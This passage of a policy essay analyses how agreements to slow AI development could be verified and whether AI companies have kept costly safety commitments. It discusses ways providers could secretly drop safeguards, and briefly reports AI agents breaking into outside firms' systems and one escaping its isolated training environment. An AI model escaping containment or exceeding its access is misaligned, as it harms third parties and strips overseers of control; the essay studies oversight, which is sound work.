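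The human methods could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its scale stayed secret for well over a decade.

The technical methods are further from use. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most needed years of research, although they thought researchers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring device in under two years. Baker and colleagues expected that the technical checks could be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. In 2026 IFP still found none of the methods mature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. It warned that governments wanting a reliable agreement now would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

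### What a finished model can do

If an agreement limits what a model can do, inspectors have to test the model itself. They must be sure they have the right model, and neither side may learn the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Without seeing the weights, inspectors could confirm that they match those of the model in use. Nvidia already sells chips with such a feature, but they may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

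The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company could start sooner. He calls them the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. But using them to verify promises between rival countries would raise the same fear of espionage that the missile inspectors did.

Even a test run in good faith can miss a dangerous ability if the model gets too little time to reason. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations to produce in a model that answers at once. A model that reasons at length or makes many attempts might need only 10²⁴. Testers would therefore have to allow as much computing for each question as a determined user could afford.

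### Safeguards at the moment of use

A provider can pass every test and later switch off its safeguards. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while people are using it, such as output filters and limits on each customer's use. Large providers already offer the basic technology for 15 of them. But these measures work only if whoever runs the model cooperates, and Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

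Cryptography could help customers check which model they are using. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a way to detect, with relatively little computation, a provider that advertises one model and serves another. A provider might substitute a version without safeguards to reduce refusals. More rigorous proofs exist for small models, but Ansari thinks they require far too much computation for frontier models and estimates that their use there is roughly five to ten years away. Running models in sealed hardware could be practical in two or three years. Proof that the right model produced an answer still wouldn't show that a separate filter had checked the conversation.

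Inspectors could also pose as customers. If a provider skips its safeguards on 1 per cent of requests at random, inspectors who send 300 test requests have a 95 per cent chance of encountering at least one skipped safeguard. But a dishonest provider may recognise the tests and apply its safeguards to all of them. Baker and colleagues add that testing public products reveals nothing about the systems that a company or government runs in private.

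A missing safeguard is much harder to detect than a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations occupies 10,000 chips for about eight months. A model answers a question in seconds, and leaving out a filter like Anthropic's changes the amount of computing by about 1 per cent, which ordinary changes in demand would hide. Removing a model's refusals can leave the amount of computing unchanged.

That would matter less if every safeguard were cheap, since a provider that would save only 1 per cent by dropping one has little reason to cheat. The difficult cases are safeguards that drive away many customers but leave no physical trace, such as the refusals that made Claude Fable 5 almost useless to biologists. Rivals have a strong reason to drop these and only a small chance of getting caught. A cap on training is therefore much easier to verify than a rule that everyone must run AI carefully,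 but a cap does not stop careless use of models that already exist.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre, combined with close monitoring of that data centre. Devices in or between the chips might then show that every copy of the model is accounted for. Verifiers would then be back to watching a limited number of sites.

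### When a dangerous model needs fewer chips

Better training methods make all of these checks harder. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need only 100 in roughly two to four years, and would fit in a shipping container instead of a site that satellites can recognise.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first. Because inspectors check each chip individually, they could still track new chips and watch known ones, though at a higher cost. But registries of specialised AI chips would miss the graphics chips in home computers, which might eventually be enough for a dangerous training run.

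Downloadable models let people skip most of the training. Someone who runs a model on a private computer has no provider to keep logs or filter the answers, and can remove its built-in safeguards with a little further training. Cloud companies can still check identities, but only those of people who rent their computers. Inspectors would have to test such a model before its developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Chip controls would then limit only how many copies someone could run at once, which might stop a person from running huge numbers of AI agents but not from getting a single dangerous answer.

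### A contest between cheats and inspectors

IFP proposes a contest in which each team gets a small computing cluster and makes mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP also wants a pilot data centre with all the necessary checks built in, and wants intelligence agencies to try to defeat those checks. Project Vela, an American research programme, set a precedent by developing ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban.

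The contest would be most informative if it tested security as well as transparency. Some teams would try to hide a training run, while others would try to steal the model weights through the inspectors' equipment. If inspectors caught 13 of 20 hidden runs, they could be reasonably confident their true success rate was above the 37.5 per cent needed in the long-delay race. If the teams trying to steal weights also got nothing useful, rival governments would have good reason to think they could safely verify a cap on training.

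Hidden sites and missing safeguards would need separate tests. A government could install 1,000 chips in an ordinary building and ask an ally's intelligence service to find them. A provider could secretly switch off a safeguard, chosen so that its absence would do no harm, for a few volunteers among its ordinary customers and ask inspectors to identify them. If the intelligence service found the chips but the inspectors could not identify the volunteers, negotiators would know to build a treaty around chips and training runs, and not to rely on it to keep unsafe AI out of everyday use.

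## Whether commitments have held when they became costly

Until inspectors can reliably check what AI companies do, coordination depends largely on companies keeping their word. Past promises are useful evidence only if they meet three conditions. Keeping the promise must have required the company to give something up, since anyone can keep a promise that requires no sacrifice. The promise should also have covered rivals, because coordination requires them to make the same sacrifice. And the company must have kept it. No commitment so far clearly meets all three.

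### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk.

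No leading company agreed to the pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter. OpenAI would have looked much the same from outside if it had quietly joined the pause.

The letter asked companies to make a large sacrifice when none had any assurance that the others would comply, and it achieved little. It isn't evidence that companies break promises, because none of the leading ones had made any.

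### Promises the companies made themselves

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, co-led by Leike, that would work on controlling superintelligent AI over four years. The promise was expensive and did not bind OpenAI's rivals. Ten months later, in May 2024, Leike resigned, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

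Companies made other promises in safety frameworks, documents in which a company describes dangerous capabilities and the precautions it will take if a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised in it to pause training if its models became dangerous before the required safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a tolerable level. But each company could decide what level was tolerable, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and xAI's was still a draft.

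Companies have sometimes kept these promises at a real but moderate cost. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it added the stricter protections its framework required. These included a kind of classifier that had at first raised computing costs by almost a quarter. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had made the framework easier to meet by no longer requiring its security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

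Companies in a hurry can also break promises that are easy to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published any safety report on the model. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, though Google said it had kept them.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

By early 2025, the frameworks of all three leading companies allowed them to relax precautions in response to what other developers did. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

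Under OpenAI's more detailed clause, from April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that adjusting won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

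These clauses have the opposite effect from the conditional promises discussed earlier, which give rivals a reason to join. Under OpenAI's clause, one careless developer anywhere can free OpenAI from part of its promise. If ten rivals each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one will is about 65 per cent. The companies also decide for themselves whether the condition has been met.

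A sensible argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, a company that refuses to offer it protects few people and loses customers. The argument is weaker when the danger is a loss of control, because each additional careless developer is another possible source of disaster.

### What Anthropic's revised policy says about pausing alone

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. In the new version, it argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the world may become less safe, because the least careful developers will set the pace. Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic would help no one by stopping training while its competitors continued.

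The policy no longer obliges Anthropic to pause when rivals are close, which is when it has the most to lose by pausing. It still promises a delay if Anthropic believes both that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, and it leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances. Some reports overstated the change by describing it as the end of Anthropic's willingness to stop.

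The revision also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it requires regular public reports on risk. Anthropic is now more honest about competition in its policy, but rivals can no longer count on it to stop first. Amodei's November essay leaves a similar gap. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but only Anthropic can say when it believes that.

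### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 4 June Anthropic argued that the world needed a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development if the risks grew. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* explains that Anthropic wanted laboratories to be able to verify that their rivals had stopped, so that nobody could use a slowdown to get ahead in secret. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should make such decisions, not private companies acting alone. Neither company gave up anything by taking its position or committed itself to slowing down.

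The July statement by employees of the leading companies was a request to the government, so it didn't bind anyone either. Around 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Altman and Musk also said that development should slow down. The agreement between rivals was remarkable, but they set no date or speed for the slowdown.

Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and ABC News reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, but the unilateral commitment drew a matching promise from a close competitor within days.

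### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some work by then. After its models broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The breach led to the two-week pause in parts of OpenAI's training. In September another agent escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin quotes OpenAI as later saying it had done this "at a real competitive cost", but the company gave no figure.

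Both pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most important work without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that a company will accept the burden of precautions before something goes wrong, since OpenAI acted only afterward and had its own reasons to prevent another break-in. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began breaking into outside systems. Heeding those warnings might have been less disruptive than stopping later.

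Altman also postponed selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could spare the company some pressure from shareholders. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay didn't leave it short of money.

### The White House Accord

The broadest commitment of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which runs xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that it calls for:

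- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the people doing all this.

The Accord covers direct rivals, which most earlier commitments didn't. But Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are outside it, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The Accord's text mentions that laws might eventually follow, and voters might welcome them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*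 (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good.

The White House and the companies agreed on the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer promise about the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the same date.

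Auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a minimum standard to apply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that they have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

The first deadlines had not passed by early December, so nobody could yet say whether the companies would keep the Accord. Keeping it should also be fairly cheap. A team, an auditor and a committee cost very little compared with training a frontier model, and the Accord doesn't require a company to delay a model that fails an audit, though it does call for the company to fix the problems.

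### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against weight theft than it could then provide. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

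StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's release slips by the full six weeks, and the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch estimates, the delay is roughly like paying 34 per cent more for the same work. That premium is much larger than the 1 per cent for a modern misuse filter, though it lasts only until Anthropic catches up.

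One commenter on the announcement wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

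In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. They used their model of AI progress, in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research, and assumed that Anthropic delayed one pretraining run while continuing the rest of its research.

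A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. During the delay, researchers have to work with the old AI model instead of the new one. If the new one would have made them 6 per cent faster, they lose 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The loss would be larger if the new AI model were much better at research, or if the delay held up other work.

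Estimates for other measures, all by people using the AI Futures Project's modelling or working for the project, put the figure in perspective.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; superintelligence: 37 days |
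| Wait 60 days | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| Cap capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing power | Rapid AI-driven acceleration: about a year |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Waiting adds so little delay because researchers can carry on with their previous model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and would have to keep it up for years to get the effect in the table. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the computing cap, which has a larger effect because it limits the research itself.

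The estimate of two to three days measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. It does not include improvements in security and alignment, which were the main reasons Anthropic wanted the six weeks. If better security prevents a single theft of the model's weights, the delay could preserve months of Anthropic's lead.

### Whether unilateral steps are worth taking

On a pessimistic reading of this record, steps that companies take alone are nearly worthless. Companies have kept promises that were a moderate burden, but they have abandoned or rewritten the ones that would have stopped them or taken a large share of their computing power. The largest sacrifice a company has made without an incident to force it may have given the world less than a week of extra time. In Gan's model, even a near-complete stop by one company achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

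One commenter on the six-week delay explains why a company might refuse to go further. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if they get there first, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. By their own estimate, stopping while rivals continue would make the world more dangerous. But the leaders of every company can believe this about their own company, in which case none will stop.

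Unilateral steps could do harm. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example draws other companies into better safety practices but also into racing towards superintelligence. He also considers the company's record mixed, because it only sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing.

On the optimistic reading, a company's sacrifice matters mostly because of what others learn from it. In the stag hunt described earlier, a player with a 30 per cent chance of beating a hasty rival had to be 80 per cent confident that the rival would be careful too. Suppose a company starts out 50 per cent confident in a rival. If a careful rival would announce a costly delay with a probability of 60 per cent, and a careless one with a probability of 20 per cent, seeing the delay raises that confidence to

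0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 per cent.

A second, independent delay would raise confidence to 90 per cent, which is enough. Signing the Accord is almost no evidence by comparison. If careful companies have a 95 per cent chance of signing and careless ones a 90 per cent chance, a signature raises confidence from 50 to only 51 per cent.

But the calculation holds only if outsiders can tell a real delay from a fake one. If a careless company would pass off a normal gap between training runs as a sacrifice half the time, the first delay would raise confidence only to about 55 per cent. Unilateral steps build much more trust when someone independent can confirm what the company gave up.

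Commitments may also give companies practice. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful partly for this reason, because a company that has tried it will know how to run one when a law requires it. Embedded evaluators could also find out what access they need before legislators write it into a bill. Such practice is valuable only if binding rules follow. Lifland and his colleagues expect safety to require many years of slowdown, and they doubt the United States can achieve that without an agreement with China.

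The record so far supports the pessimists about the direct effects, but the most relevant steps are only weeks or months old, which is too recent to refute the optimists about the indirect effects.

### What companies do in 2027

The first test will come in January, when Anthropic is due to start its delayed training run. Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security. If Anthropic publishes that standard and outside evaluators confirm that the company has met it, training will have really depended on meeting it. Extending the delay because the work wasn't finished would be even stronger evidence. If training starts on schedule without Anthropic explaining what improved, sceptics will have good reason to doubt that it depended on any safety standard.

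How rivals respond matters more. If OpenAI or Google delays one of its own models before any incident, or adopts a waiting period, companies will have started to follow Anthropic's example. If they use the six weeks to get ahead and Anthropic then drops its 14-day wait, companies will have learned not to go first.

The Accord's auditors will provide useful evidence only when they find something seriously wrong shortly before a launch. A company that postpones the launch while a competitor releases a new model will have kept a costly promise. Hiring an auditor by 31 December shows much less. An auditor's resignation would also be revealing, as would a company's decision to replace an auditor after a critical report.

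Companies would find it harder to fake a pause if they published how they divide their computing power. Larsen and Dean want them to do this regularly, with an independent auditor checking the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research and 4 per cent on other research, including safety. If the company announced a slowdown but the capabilities share stayed at 64 per cent, it would have rearranged its research without reducing it. If that share fell to 20 per cent and stayed there after a rival launched a stronger model, the company would be making a large sacrifice under pressure.

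Finally, companies could support a law that makes their voluntary steps mandatory and lets an enforcer stop a launch. People who see unilateral steps as preparation for binding rules should expect companies to seek such a law, and to keep supporting it once lawmakers add penalties. If companies instead cite their evaluators, waiting periods and Accord as reasons no law is needed, those steps will have delayed the coordination they were meant to make possible.
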